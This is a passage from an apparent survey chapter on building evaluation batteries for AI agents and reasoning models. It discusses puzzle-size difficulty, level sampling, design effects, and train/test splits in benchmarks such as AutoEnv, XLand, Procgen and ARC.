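The experiment was not perfectly controlled, because the reversed GridNavigation was a simplified version of the game and the agent was warned in FieldDetection that meanings might be reversed. The FieldDetection result is also weak evidence, since two of the three runs scored about 0.4, as in the original, and one scored zero. Still, the three results together make it likely that reversing meanings adds difficulty.

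Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that the eight reversed environments in the benchmark probably have simpler rules. They have slightly fewer actions on average (5.75 against 6.14) and less code (414 lines against 469), though both are crude measures of simplicity. The designer could avoid differences in rule complexity by giving every game both an ordinary and a reversed version. AutoEnv is well suited to this because it separates rules from appearance.

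### Puzzle size and *The Illusion of Thinking*

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) used puzzle size to set difficulty for reasoning models, language models trained to write out long reasoning before they answer. A simulator checked every move of the models' solutions to four kinds of puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks to another peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In River Crossing, *n* actors and their *n* managers share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's manager unless the actor's own manager is there too.

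Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 did well on small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Around this point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were mostly well below the limit of 64,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models' reasoning was fundamentally limited.

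#### Unsolvable puzzles and output limits

Shojaee and colleagues originally included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that these puzzles have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed them, but reply that the models mostly failed from three pairs on, where a solution needs only 11 crossings. The unsolvable puzzles do not explain the failures on smaller ones.

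Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable puzzles. The model reliably got 100 pairs across with a boat that held four people, but struggled with four or five pairs when the boat held three. A four-person boat allows a simple method: two pairs cross, one pair brings the boat back, and this repeats until everyone is across. Every actor stays with their own manager throughout. Moving 100 pairs this way takes 197 crossings, but the hundredth pair is no harder to plan for than the third. The number of pairs is therefore a bad measure of difficulty unless the size of the boat stays fixed.

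Lawsen also argued that the models ran into answer-length limits. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 disks, and the 255 moves for eight disks need about 2,550. Lawsen first put the limit much lower, assuming that models wrote out the whole list of moves at every step, and later corrected this. The revised argument is that models stop on their own because the answer would be too long, and some outputs include this explanation.

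Answer length can explain some unfinished answers, but probably not most of the failures. Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255 with eight disks, and within the first 100 of 1,023 with ten. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, which should rule out length as the cause, but it still began to fail at around eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, they struggled from four disks on, often moving disks back and forth without breaking any rules.

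Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks. Their accuracy was very high, though there were few trials. But writing a well-known program is a different ability from carrying out 32,767 moves without a mistake, so the new format changed what the test measured.

#### Why accuracy can collapse without a change in reasoning

If a model gets each move right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it completes *L* moves with probability *pᴸ*. Since each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even a constant error rate makes the success rate fall steeply:

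| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | 60% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

On the Tower of Hanoi, a model that makes one mistake per hundred moves seems to collapse between five and eight disks, even though its error rate per move stays the same. Cutting that error rate by a factor of ten raises that range by a little over three disks.

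A constant error rate does not explain all the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 moves with ten disks. It was almost perfect on the 31 moves for five disks, yet failed at the 11 crossings for three pairs in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that River Crossing puzzles of this size are rare in training data, and they compare results by size only within one type of puzzle. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) adds the number of possible actions and how local each move's effect is to the growth in solution length.

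#### Results with later models

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again report abrupt drops in accuracy, often of more than 50 per cent. They propose that accuracy should fall gradually if a model truly reasons and suddenly if it relies on superficial patterns. But they also give the formula *pᴸ*, which predicts a sudden fall for any model with a small, constant error rate, so a sharp drop is poor evidence for either explanation.

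*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. The models get ten disks every time but have to produce only the first *c* moves, and the disks have random labels so that the models can't recite a memorised solution. Accuracy still collapses as *c* grows, as it would if small random errors were accumulating. This is better evidence than the original curves because the number of disks is fixed. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the best strategy and asks it to write down the position after every move, so researchers can tell a badly chosen move from a mistake in carrying it out.

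The difficulty at which performance collapses also depends on the system built around the model. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) presents MAKER, a system that splits the Tower of Hanoi into single moves and decides each one by a vote among repeated model calls. It solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes just over a million moves. That result measures the model together with the voting procedure, whereas Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know what a model can do in a single answer.

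Increasing a maze's side length can have a similar side effect if every episode ends after 500 steps. A wall-follower in a maze without loops or doors uses each passage at most twice, so it never needs more than 336 steps in a 13-by-13 maze but can need over 500 in a 17-by-17 one. Some of its failures in the larger mazes would come from the step limit alone. The designer could prevent these failures by raising the limit in proportion to the number of cells.

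## Choosing the tasks that make up the battery

A generator can produce far more levels than a battery needs, so the designer has to choose a few hundred or a few thousand of them. If the designer draws them at random, the sample will mostly contain the kinds of levels the generator makes most often. A larger sample may also add less information than expected, because an agent that succeeds or fails on one level tends to do the same on similar ones.

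### Random samples and rare levels

The 3 by 3 maze is small enough to count every case. The agent starts in cell 1 and the goal is in cell 9. Of the 192 mazes with exactly one path between any two cells, 170 have a four-step route to the goal, 20 have a six-step route and two have an eight-step route. Even when every maze is equally likely, as with Wilson's algorithm, the route lengths are not:

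| Steps to the goal | Different mazes | Expected number in a random sample of 300 | Number in an even sample of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 170 | 266 | 100 |
| 6 | 20 | 31 | 100 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 100 |

An agent that completes every four-step route but none of the longer ones would score about 89 per cent on the random sample and 33 per cent on the even sample. The random sample would also contain only about three mazes with eight-step routes, too few to estimate how well an agent does on them.

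Sampling evenly across route lengths also has drawbacks. The generator has to make 96 mazes on average to find one with an eight-step route. Only two such mazes exist, and they are mirror images, so the 100 entries in the last row would be 50 copies of each. Larger mazes offer more choice, but a designer should still check how many different levels are possible in each group before filling it.

The average over an even sample also depends on how the designer grouped the levels. Weighting the three success rates by 170, 20 and 2 gives the average over random mazes.

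### Vastness, smoothness and diversity in XLand

Stooke and colleagues describe XLand's task space as vast, smooth and diverse. It is vast because it contains an enormous number of worlds and games. A task space is smooth if a small change to a task changes its properties only slightly, and diverse if many small changes can add up to a very different task.

To say what a small change is, they define a distance between two goals:

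$$d(g, g') = \frac{\text{combinations that reward exactly one of the two goals}}{\text{all possible combinations}}$$

Each combination again sets every predicate to true or false. The goals "hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the yellow sphere while near the yellow pyramid" involve two predicates, which allow four combinations. The goals differ only when the player holds the sphere away from the pyramid, so the distance between them is 1/4. The distance between two games is the average distance between the corresponding players' goals.

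Stooke and colleagues prove that the exploration difficulties of two games differ by at most the distance between the games. In the example, a single player's exploration difficulty rises from 1/2 to 3/4, exactly the maximum this bound allows. For worlds, they applied up to 30 small changes to landscapes of 9 by 9 tiles. The resulting change in path lengths stayed within a roughly linear limit set by the change in tile heights, although a few small changes sometimes altered a landscape considerably.

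Smoothness helps a designer because a well-spread sample can then represent the tasks between its members. But these results are about properties of the tasks, and an agent's score can change much more abruptly. For example, raising one tile may close the only passage the agent knows how to find.

The distance also does not measure how different two tasks are for a player. Since a player can hold only one object, "hold the yellow sphere" and "hold the purple sphere" have three possible combinations of true and false. The two goals differ in two of them, so their distance is 2/3. "Hold the yellow sphere" and "be near the yellow pyramid" are only 1/2 apart, although they require different actions. Stooke and colleagues assume that colour has a negligible effect on how hard a task is. A designer who chose goals only by distance could therefore end up with many copies of the same task in different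 colours.

### How XLand's test set was chosen

None of the three properties determines how often a random draw produces a particular kind of task. Stooke and colleagues warn that a few thousand arbitrary draws could seriously underrepresent XLand's variety, and they use different methods for choosing games, worlds and co-players.

The games have two or three players, with at most three options per goal, three predicates per option and six different predicates in total, which keeps the rules simple enough for a person to understand quickly. The games are then sorted into buckets by competitiveness and balance. *Balance* is the highest degree of cooperation a game could have if the objects in the players' goals swapped colours. Rock-paper-scissors is fully competitive and fully balanced.

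Every bucket, including those for extreme values, contributes the same number of games. Fully competitive games are therefore well represented, even though random combinations of predicates almost never produce them. Within each bucket, the games are spread equally over the different numbers of options and predicates.

Stooke and colleagues also remove trivial games, in which every possible combination rewards the agent or none does. A game like hide and seek would pass this filter despite its exploration difficulty of 0, because the agent's own reward still depends on what happens.

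The worlds come mostly from the collection that evolved alongside an agent learning to find an object. Stooke and colleagues sample these worlds evenly by when they appeared, so that both simple early worlds and complicated late ones are included. They then reflect some worlds and move objects around. Worlds with a single central island or with areas joined by door-like bottlenecks were rare in this collection, so they use Wave Function Collapse to add more. This fills the gaps they noticed, but the scale from simple to complicated still reflects one agent's progress on one kind of goal.

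The result is 1,678 pairs of a world and a game. The agent plays each pair with seven different co-players, which makes 11,746 tasks. One co-player never moves, another acts at random, and the others are agents from earlier stages of the research, some of which had trained only on simpler games. A co-player can change what the agent has to do, for example by carrying away the sphere the agent needs. But tasks that share a world and a game are still likely to be similar, so the 11,746 tasks contain less information than the same number of unrelated ones.

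### Mapping what a generator produces

To sample evenly over a feature, a designer has to know which values the generator produces and how often. Smith and Whitehead (2010), in *Analyzing the Expressive Range of a Level Generator*, introduced a method for finding out. They argued that a generator that makes tens of thousands of levels in minutes is useless if many of them are effectively identical. Their *expressive range analysis* has four steps:

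1. Choose measures that describe a whole level and are not simply the generator's own settings.
2. Generate many levels and measure each one.
3. Plot the levels on a chart with one measure on each axis, and show how many fall in each region.
4. Change the generator's settings and compare the charts.

Launchpad generates levels for platform games by creating a rhythm of jumps and waits and turning each action into an obstacle. Its levels were scored on linearity and leniency. Linearity is based on how far the platforms lie from a straight line, and leniency depends on how many obstacles can harm the player. For instance, an enemy or a gap counts as 1, and a jump with no gap counts as −1.

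The chart of 10,000 levels showed an unexpected bias towards straight ones. Smith and Whitehead traced it to a small rule they had added late in development because early levels had seemed to lack patterns. The rule made Launchpad slightly more likely to repeat an obstacle it had already used, so repeated upward jumps formed long, straight slopes. Smith and Whitehead write that they would not have realised the rule had such large effects without the analysis.

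A designer can use such a chart to choose levels by taking the same number from each region. XLand's buckets work this way, with competitiveness on one axis and balance on the other. Filtering can reduce the variety of levels, so it helps to redraw the chart afterward. When Smith and Whitehead kept only the roughly 100 of 10,000 Launchpad levels that best fitted a straight line, nearly all the variation in linearity disappeared.

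The main weakness is that a chart shows variation only in the chosen measures. Launchpad never lets the player choose between paths or turn around, and a chart of linearity and leniency would not show this. *Why Oatmeal is Cheap* (2023) says the method is useful only if researchers choose the measures carefully. *Landmarks, Monuments, and Beacons* (2025) argues that the measures often miss what distinguishes one piece of content from another. It discusses the "oatmeal problem", Compton's term for how generated content tends to seem much the same, however complex it is.

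Game designers can ask players whether levels feel different, and Shaker, Smith and Yannakakis, in *Evaluating content generators*, discuss questionnaires as well as charts. For a battery, it matters more whether levels test agents in different ways. If every agent that solves one level also solves another, the second adds little, even if the two are far apart on a chart. *Procedural Content Metageneration via Program Search and Continual Abstraction Discovery* (2026), in which language models write level generators for Sokoban and three other games, argues that the only way to judge a generator's quality is to run it repeatedly and evaluate the resulting behaviour.

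### How many independent tasks a battery contains

Suppose a battery has 36 environments with ten levels each. If an agent has solved nine levels of an environment, it will probably solve the tenth, so the tenth result provides little new information. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the *design effect*:

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho \qquad\qquad n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{D}$$

Here *m* is the number of levels per environment, *n* is the total number of levels, and *n*_eff is the number of independent tasks that would give equally precise results. The correlation *ρ* measures how similar an agent's results are within an environment. It is 0 if success on one level doesn't help predict success on the others, and 1 if the agent always solves all of an environment's levels or none of them.

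With ten levels per environment and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 360 levels carry about as much information as 65 independent tasks. For an agent that solves half the levels, the standard error is 6.2 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for 360 independent tasks.

Adding environments helps much more than adding levels:

| Environments | Levels in each | Total levels | Equivalent independent tasks | Standard error at 50% success |
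|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 5 | 180 | 60 | 6.5 points |
| 36 | 10 | 360 | 65 | 6.2 points |
| 36 | 100 | 3,600 | 71 | 5.9 points |
| 72 | 5 | 360 | 120 | 4.6 points |
| 360 | 1 | 360 | 360 | 2.6 points |

With 36 environments, the equivalent number can never exceed 72, however many levels each one has.

AutoEnv's benchmark is similar to this example, with 358 levels in 36 environments, and its results suggest that a correlation of 0.5 is realistic. In the 18 environments that are pass-or-fail, GPT-5 solved every level in five and at most 20 per cent of levels in seven others. The spread of success rates implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 for GPT-5 and o3, roughly 0.4 for Claude 4 Sonnet, and only a little above 0.1 for GPT-4o-mini, which failed almost everywhere.

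The larger standard error applies when the 36 environments represent a wider range of possible environments. Someone who cares only about these 36 can ignore the differences between them, which reduces the standard error to about 1.9 points. Zhang, Peng and colleagues report that GPT-5 averaged 46.80 with a standard deviation of 0.57 over three runs, so the result is repeatable, but GPT-5 might not score about 47 per cent on another 36 environments.

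The same calculation applies to the other batteries. In the maze battery, each combination of size and doors has 600 levels, but the designer may use the same 100 layouts in all six colours. If the agent is deterministic and colour doesn't affect it, its results on the six copies of a layout have a correlation of 1, and the 600 levels are equivalent to 100 independent levels. The maximum standard error then rises from two percentage points to five. XLand's 11,746 tasks form groups of seven, so a correlation of 0.5 within groups would make them equivalent to about 2,900 independent tasks.

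### How AutoEnv's 36 environments were selected

Zhang, Peng and colleagues had 65 environments left after filtering and chose 36 of them by rule type and difficulty. They wanted a variety of rewards, observations and meanings, and they left out environments that were too easy or too hard to be informative. The selection looks balanced on each property separately. Half of the environments are pass-or-fail and half award points along the way, while 15 show the agent everything relevant and 21 show only part of it. The combinations are much less even:

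| Meanings of words | Full view, pass or fail | Full view, points | Partial view, pass or fail | Partial view, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Reversed | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Only two environments combine reversed meanings with a full view, so the benchmark provides little evidence about how agents handle that combination. Including equal numbers of environments for each combination, as in XLand's buckets, would have avoided this, although the 65 environments may not have included enough suitable ones.

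Zhang, Peng and colleagues also list the skills that each environment requires. They label all 36 as requiring planning, so no comparison within the benchmark can show how planning affects the results. Only three involve other agents or an opponent. The labels also need checking, because one list describes environment 24 as a memory game and another describes it as a sliding puzzle.

### From six environments to 36

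The same paper tested learning methods on the benchmark. In most of these methods, a language model studies an agent's attempts and then rewrites the agent's instructions or program, for up to ten rounds. The largest gain in average score from any single method was 7 to 8 points on six environments, but 3 points on all 36, from 39.41 to 42.40 per cent. Zhang, Peng and colleagues conclude that a fixed learning method becomes less useful as environments become more diverse.

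The comparison does not isolate the number of environments, because the model and the set of methods changed as well. Here are the gains for the four methods that all three experiments share:

| What the language model does | Six environments, Qwen-2.5-7B | Six environments, DeepSeek-V3.1 | 36 environments, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infers the rules, rewrites the instructions | +1.4 | +3.7 | +3.0 |
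| Infers the rules, rewrites the agent | +7.2 | +5.8 | +1.0 |
| Diagnoses mistakes, rewrites the instructions | +2.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Diagnoses mistakes, rewrites the agent | +4.8 | +0.9 | −1.7 |

The method that did best on 36 environments had shown little advantage on six. The two methods that rewrite the agent did much worse on 36 environments than they had with Qwen on six. With Qwen, all of the gain from inferring the rules and rewriting the agent came from two of the six environments, where scores rose by 19 and 27 points, and a gain that depends on so few environments can easily disappear in a larger set.

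There is also a statistical reason to expect the best method's gain to shrink. If researchers choose environments at random, any one method has the same expected gain on six environments as on 36. But the average over six is noisier, so the top method among several is more likely to have come first by luck.

A chart in the paper ranks the environments by how much a method helped, and plots the average gain over the top one, the top two and so on. This average can never rise as environments are added, so the chart would slope downwards for any method whose gains vary, and the slope alone doesn't confirm the decline. A fairer experiment would use the same model and methods on many random subsets of six, 12 and 24 environments.

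The larger set does support the claim that different environments favour different methods. Choosing the best of the four methods for each environment gives an average of 47.75 per cent, more than five points above the best single method. Some of that advantage is probably luck, because picking the highest of four noisy scores raises the average even when the methods are equally good.

### ClawEnvKit's small and full batteries

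If similar tasks add little, a small battery might do almost as well as a large one. *ClawEnvKit* presents its 104-task version as a cheap substitute for the full 1,040 tasks, but MiniMax M2.5 is not the only exception to its claim that the scores differ by less than 2 per cent. Among the eight models and nine agent programs tested, the difference is more than two points in six cases:

| System | Full battery | Small battery | Difference |
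|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 43.6 | 51.4 | +7.8 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 49.4 | 44.9 | −4.5 |
| NanoClaw | 63.7 | 67.8 | +4.1 |
| PicoClaw | 53.2 | 50.0 | −3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 58.8 | 56.5 | −2.3 |
| ZeroClaw | 57.1 | 54.9 | −2.2 |

We should expect differences of a few points from a sample this small. If scores on single tasks have a standard deviation of 30 points, the average of 104 independent tasks has a standard error of about three. The small battery can therefore distinguish a system that scores 50 from one that scores 65, but it is unreliable for closer comparisons. For example, MiniMax M2.7 leads M2.5 by 5.8 points on the full battery and trails it by 6.5 on the small one.

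The full battery may also add less information than its size suggests. Both batteries use the same 104 human-written scenarios, with one generated task per scenario in the small battery and ten in the full one. With a correlation of 0.5 within each scenario, the full battery's 1,040 tasks are worth about 189 independent ones, less than twice the number in the small battery. The tasks also cover only 34 combinations of services, so many scenarios use the same combination. Every agent program tested scored above 85 per cent on some combinations, while another was consistently hard, which suggests that tasks with the same services tend to have similar results.

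The same generator made both batteries, so even perfect agreement between them would show only that 104 tasks are enough to estimate the average over the kind of tasks it produces. If the generator never produces a calendar with conflicting time zones, neither battery can test whether agents handle one. Running the same systems on the original human-written tasks would be a better check, and running them on tasks from a different set of scenarios would be better still.

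## Separating training tasks from test tasks

A test measures how well an agent handles new tasks only if the agent has not practised on them. A generator can supply new levels from unused seeds, but the score also depends on how many levels the agent practised on and how the test levels differ from them, so the designer has to decide both.

### How many training levels close the gap

Cobbe and colleagues measured the effect of the number of training levels in CoinRun. They used PPO to train agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and also trained agents that got a new level in every episode. Every agent trained for 256 million steps, whatever the size of its set. With a neural network called IMPALA-CNN, the agents solved these percentages of levels:

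| Training levels | Training levels solved | New levels solved | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% | 32.8 points |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% | 18.9 points |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% | 6.9 points |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% | 1.8 points |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% | 0.3 points |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% | −0.2 points |

They repeated the experiment with a smaller network. With 100 training levels, agents with either network solved about 67 per cent of new levels. With 500 training levels, the smaller network solved 71 per cent and IMPALA-CNN solved 80 per cent. With 4,000, the figures were 78 and 96 per cent. If the experiment had used only 100 training levels, the choice of network would have seemed to make no difference.

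For Procgen, Cobbe and colleagues extended the range to 100,000 levels and trained agents for 200 million steps. The agents overfitted strongly to small training sets in almost all of the 16 games, and closing the gap between training and test scores took as many as 10,000 levels. Even that many is not always enough, since agents in RandomMazes still had a gap of nearly 12 points after training on 16,000 mazes.

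In many games, the training score also rose once the training set passed a certain size, even though a larger set is harder to memorise. In a variant of CoinRun with several coins per level, agents trained on 100 levels scored 14.0 on those levels and 2.2 on new ones. Agents trained on 1,600 levels scored 10.4 and 8.9, and those trained on 409,600 scored 15.2 on both. Cobbe and colleagues think that a large, varied set works as a curriculum, because skills that carry over between training levels help with all of them.

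The fixed sequence of levels was the most misleading training set, because agents only seemed to make progress on it. They rarely got past the twentieth level, so they kept practising the opening ones, much as agents had long done in Atari games.

### The 500-level and 200-level protocols

Training on many sets of different sizes takes too much computation to repeat for every new method, so Cobbe and colleagues recommend one training set size for each difficulty setting. In the hard setting, agents train on 500 levels for 200 million steps, which takes about 24 hours of GPU time per game. Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 because agents begin to generalise at around that number. In the easy setting, agents train on 200 levels for 25 million steps, which takes about three hours. The test uses the full distribution of levels.

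A score under these protocols measures how well a learning method generalises from a few hundred examples, not the best performance it could reach. CoinRun agents with IMPALA-CNN solved 80 per cent of new levels after training on 500 levels and 98 per cent after training on an unlimited supply.

Researchers have not always kept to the recommended numbers. *Impoola* (2025), which presents a modified network for agents that learn from images, describes the hard protocol as 1,000 levels and 100 million steps. Xie and Zhang (2025), in *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained on 500 hard levels, but for 50 million steps and on only eight of the games. Their method raised PPO's average score on the full distribution of levels from 2.9 to about 5.5. These are raw scores averaged over all of training, so they reflect learning speed as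 well as final performance and aren't directly comparable with final scores from other papers.

### Recent results on Procgen

Most recent papers use the 200-level protocol and rescale the scores so that zero is roughly what an agent can get without seeing the screen and one is close to the best possible score. Many papers report the interquartile mean, which leaves out the highest and lowest quarters of the scores to reduce the influence of extreme results.

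| Agent | Year | Interquartile mean on test levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, standard version | 2020 | 0.27 |
| VSOP | 2024 | 0.43 |
| VSOP-3D+ | 2024 | 0.70 |
| HYPER++ | 2025 | 0.40 |
| Stabilised Q-learning | 2026 | 0.39 |

*Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (Jesson and Jiang, 2024) reports the highest score. Jesson and Jiang gave an existing algorithm, VSOP, a wider network that processes the last 16 frames together instead of a single frame. A smaller version of this change did not help PPO in the same way and made it worse in some games, so the better network was not enough by itself. They suspect PPO explores too little to collect the varied experience a larger network needs.

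The PPO and Q-learning scores are from Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*. Their agent improved most in games with frequent rewards, such as BigFish, while Chaser, Heist and Maze remained difficult. *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klein, Lang and colleagues, 2025) introduced HYPER++, an agent whose network uses hyperbolic geometry. The HYPER++ scores are on a slightly different scale because they set zero at the score of random play.

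HYPER++ beats ordinary PPO on average over 16 games, but not in the games based on mazes, so the average is a poor guide to how well an agent navigates them. In Maze, an agent gets 10 for reaching the cheese, and an agent that cannot see the screen averages about 5. On new levels, ordinary PPO scored 6.43 and HYPER++ scored 5.17. In Heist, where a blind agent gets about 3.5, ordinary PPO scored 3.68 and HYPER++ scored 2.28.

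Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, compared trained PPO agents with an agent that acts at random. After 25 million steps, the trained agents completed 69 per cent of the Heist levels they had practised on, while the random agent completed 35 per cent. On new levels, the trained agents completed 30 per cent and the random agent 32 per cent. The training had produced no measurable skill that carried over to new levels, but without the random baseline a reader might take the 30 per cent as evidence of learning. Keshari's agents trained in an unusual configuration with few updates, but the original Procgen results for Heist also ended close to random play.

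The way an agent picks its actions during the test can matter as much as the training set. PPO learns a probability for each action, and a tester can either draw actions with these probabilities or always take the most probable one. In Miner, a digging game, Keshari's agents scored 5.93 on new levels when actions were drawn and 0.60 when the most probable action was always taken, while random play scored 1.17. This may be because an agent that always takes the most probable action can get stuck repeating the same mistake. Keshari examined the code behind 11 earlier Procgen studies that tested on new levels. All of them drew actions from the learned probabilities for agents of this type, but nine did not set this explicitly in their evaluation code.

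### Splits for the maze battery

Procgen's protocols can only vary the number of seeds. The maze battery has three sizes, three numbers of doors and six wall colours, so it allows more ways to separate training tasks from test tasks.

| Split | Training mazes | Test mazes | What a good score is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few seeds against all seeds | Layouts 1–20 of each combination | Layouts 1–100 | Solving familiar kinds of maze, partly from memory |
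| Held-out seeds only | Layouts 1–20 | Layouts 21–100 | Solving new mazes of familiar kinds |
| Interpolation | Sides of 9 and 17 | Sides of 13 | Handling sizes between familiar ones |
| New combinations | Six combinations of size and doors | The other three | Combining skills learned separately |
| Extrapolation | Sides of 9 and 13 | Sides of 17 | Handling larger mazes than any in training |
| New appearance | Five colours | The sixth colour | Ignoring the colour of the walls |

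The last three splits correspond to kinds of generalisation that Kirk and colleagues take from research on language: systematicity (recombining known parts), productivity (going beyond the lengths seen in training) and substitutivity (coping with a replacement that makes no real difference). They also warn that a method that improves one kind could harm another. An agent that ranks first on held-out seeds may therefore rank last on larger mazes, so anyone who claims that it "generalises better" needs to say which split they mean.

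#### Seeds and duplicates

Testing on all seeds is harmless in Procgen because the 200 training levels are a tiny share of the possible levels. But in the maze battery, a fifth of the test mazes would come from the training set. An agent that has memorised its training mazes and solves half of the new ones would score 60 per cent instead of 50.

Holding out seeds does not fully separate training tasks from test tasks, because two seeds can produce the same maze. A 3 by 3 grid has only 192 mazes with one path between any two cells. If a generator makes them all equally often and an agent trains on 200 seeds, about 65 per cent of unused seeds will give a maze that the agent has already seen. The designer should therefore compare the mazes themselves, including rotations and mirror images. If the battery shows each layout in six wall colours, all six versions should go in the same set, because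 an agent could otherwise memorise a route in one colour and repeat it in another.

The designer should also fix the test seeds. By default, Procgen draws a different set of test levels for each evaluation. Keshari compared two networks on three such sets of new Heist levels. The p-value for the difference between the networks ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant depended on the draw.

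#### Telling novelty from difficulty

Testing interpolation or extrapolation requires parameters whose values the designer can order, such as side length or the number of doors. Cobbe and colleagues credit Packer and colleagues with an early benchmark of this kind. In 2018, it tested agents on six classic control tasks, with different parameter ranges for training and testing.

An agent may score low on mazes larger than those it trained on because they are harder, because their size is unfamiliar, or both. Comparing it with a second agent that has also trained on the larger size can separate the two effects. Suppose the first agent trains on mazes with sides of 9 and 13, then solves 90 per cent of new mazes of those sizes and 50 per cent of mazes with sides of 17. The second agent gets the same amount of training on all three sizes, with different layouts, and solves 60 per cent of the same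 large mazes. About 30 points of the first agent's 40-point drop would then come from difficulty and 10 from unfamiliarity.

For new combinations, the designer can reduce the problem by holding out three, such as 9 cells with two doors, 13 cells with one and 17 cells with none. Each size and each number of doors then appears twice in training and once in the test. If the designer held out only the 17-cell mazes with two doors, the test would consist of the hardest combination. The second agent is still a useful check, because a combination of size and doors may be harder than either suggests alone.

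### Keeping training tasks away from the test set

Two different levels can be so similar that practicing one amounts to practicing the other. To address this in XLand, Stooke and colleagues excluded from training both the games and worlds in the test set and those close to them.

Guarding against near-copies of test levels in the training set makes most sense when a program creates levels by editing earlier ones. Many of XLand's test worlds came from a collection that grew through small alterations, so a test world could easily have had a near-copy in training. Random mazes are less likely to have near-copies, unless they are very small. Two random 13-by-13-cell mazes share only slightly more than half of their openings on average.

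Excluding training tasks that are close to test tasks works only as well as the measure of distance. By XLand's measure, changing the colour of the sphere in a goal can produce a more distant goal than adding a second condition. A rule that removed a test goal's close neighbours from the training set could therefore exclude the version with the extra condition and keep the recoloured one. A designer who considers colour incidental can avoid this by giving all goals a standard set of colours before comparing them.

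DeepMind used a simpler rule for AdA, a later agent that adapts to new tasks in an extended XLand within a few attempts. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Adaptive Agent Team, 2023) tested AdA on 1,000 tasks and excluded repeated games. A program can check for exact repeats without a measure of distance, but a rule that excludes only exact repeats would still count a recoloured game as new.

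### Chollet's objection to known generators

François Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score does not show that an agent is intelligent if its developers could have achieved it with built-in knowledge or unlimited practice. A fixed generator makes both possible, however the seeds are chosen. Developers who work out how the program builds its tasks can write a solution for all of them, and developers who can run the program can train on as many tasks as they like. Chollet therefore made most of the puzzles in his own test, ARC, by hand. In each puzzle, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one into the other and applies it to a new grid.

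In the maze battery, a breadth-first search over positions and keys solves every level if the whole maze is visible. It would pass the tests with held-out seeds, new sizes, new combinations and new colours, even though it cannot learn. No split of the generator's levels into training and test sets could distinguish this program from an agent that had learned for itself how to solve mazes.

The search program can plan routes through unfamiliar mazes, which is the capability the battery was meant to test. A company that needs a route planner has no reason to care how the program got that ability. But the score is misleading when someone takes it as evidence that the agent could master other tasks its developers did not expect.

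A richer generator only partly answers the objection. Knowing Kruskal's algorithm nearly tells a developer how to solve every maze it generates, whereas knowing how XLand combines its predicates does not tell a developer how to win every game. But the agent can still practise with the same physics, objects and few relations that it will meet in the test. XLand's hand-written tasks test somewhat more, since a person chose them for particular skills, but they are also limited to what the simulator provides.

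Chollet's argument concerns a fixed generator. He also considers having one program keep inventing tasks for another, with both improving together. Developers could not prepare for such a test by studying an old version of the generator. But as with any test that adapts to an agent, the scores of different agents would not be directly comparable.

Writing tasks by hand does not prevent practice either. Michael Hodel's *Addressing the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus via Procedural Example Generation* (2024) provides a program for each of ARC's 400 training puzzles that produces new examples of it. Developers can use these programs to give their agents as much practice as they like on ARC's style of puzzle. Test designers protect a test by keeping some of its rules secret, and they could do the same with a generator by publishing one set of rules and testing on another.

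### Fresh questions for language models

Researchers know exactly which levels an agent trained from scratch has practised on, but a language model's training data covers a large part of the internet and may include the test questions and their answers. An obvious remedy is to generate new questions. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) tried this with GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, by turning 100 of its questions into templates and generating 50 versions of each with different names and numbers.

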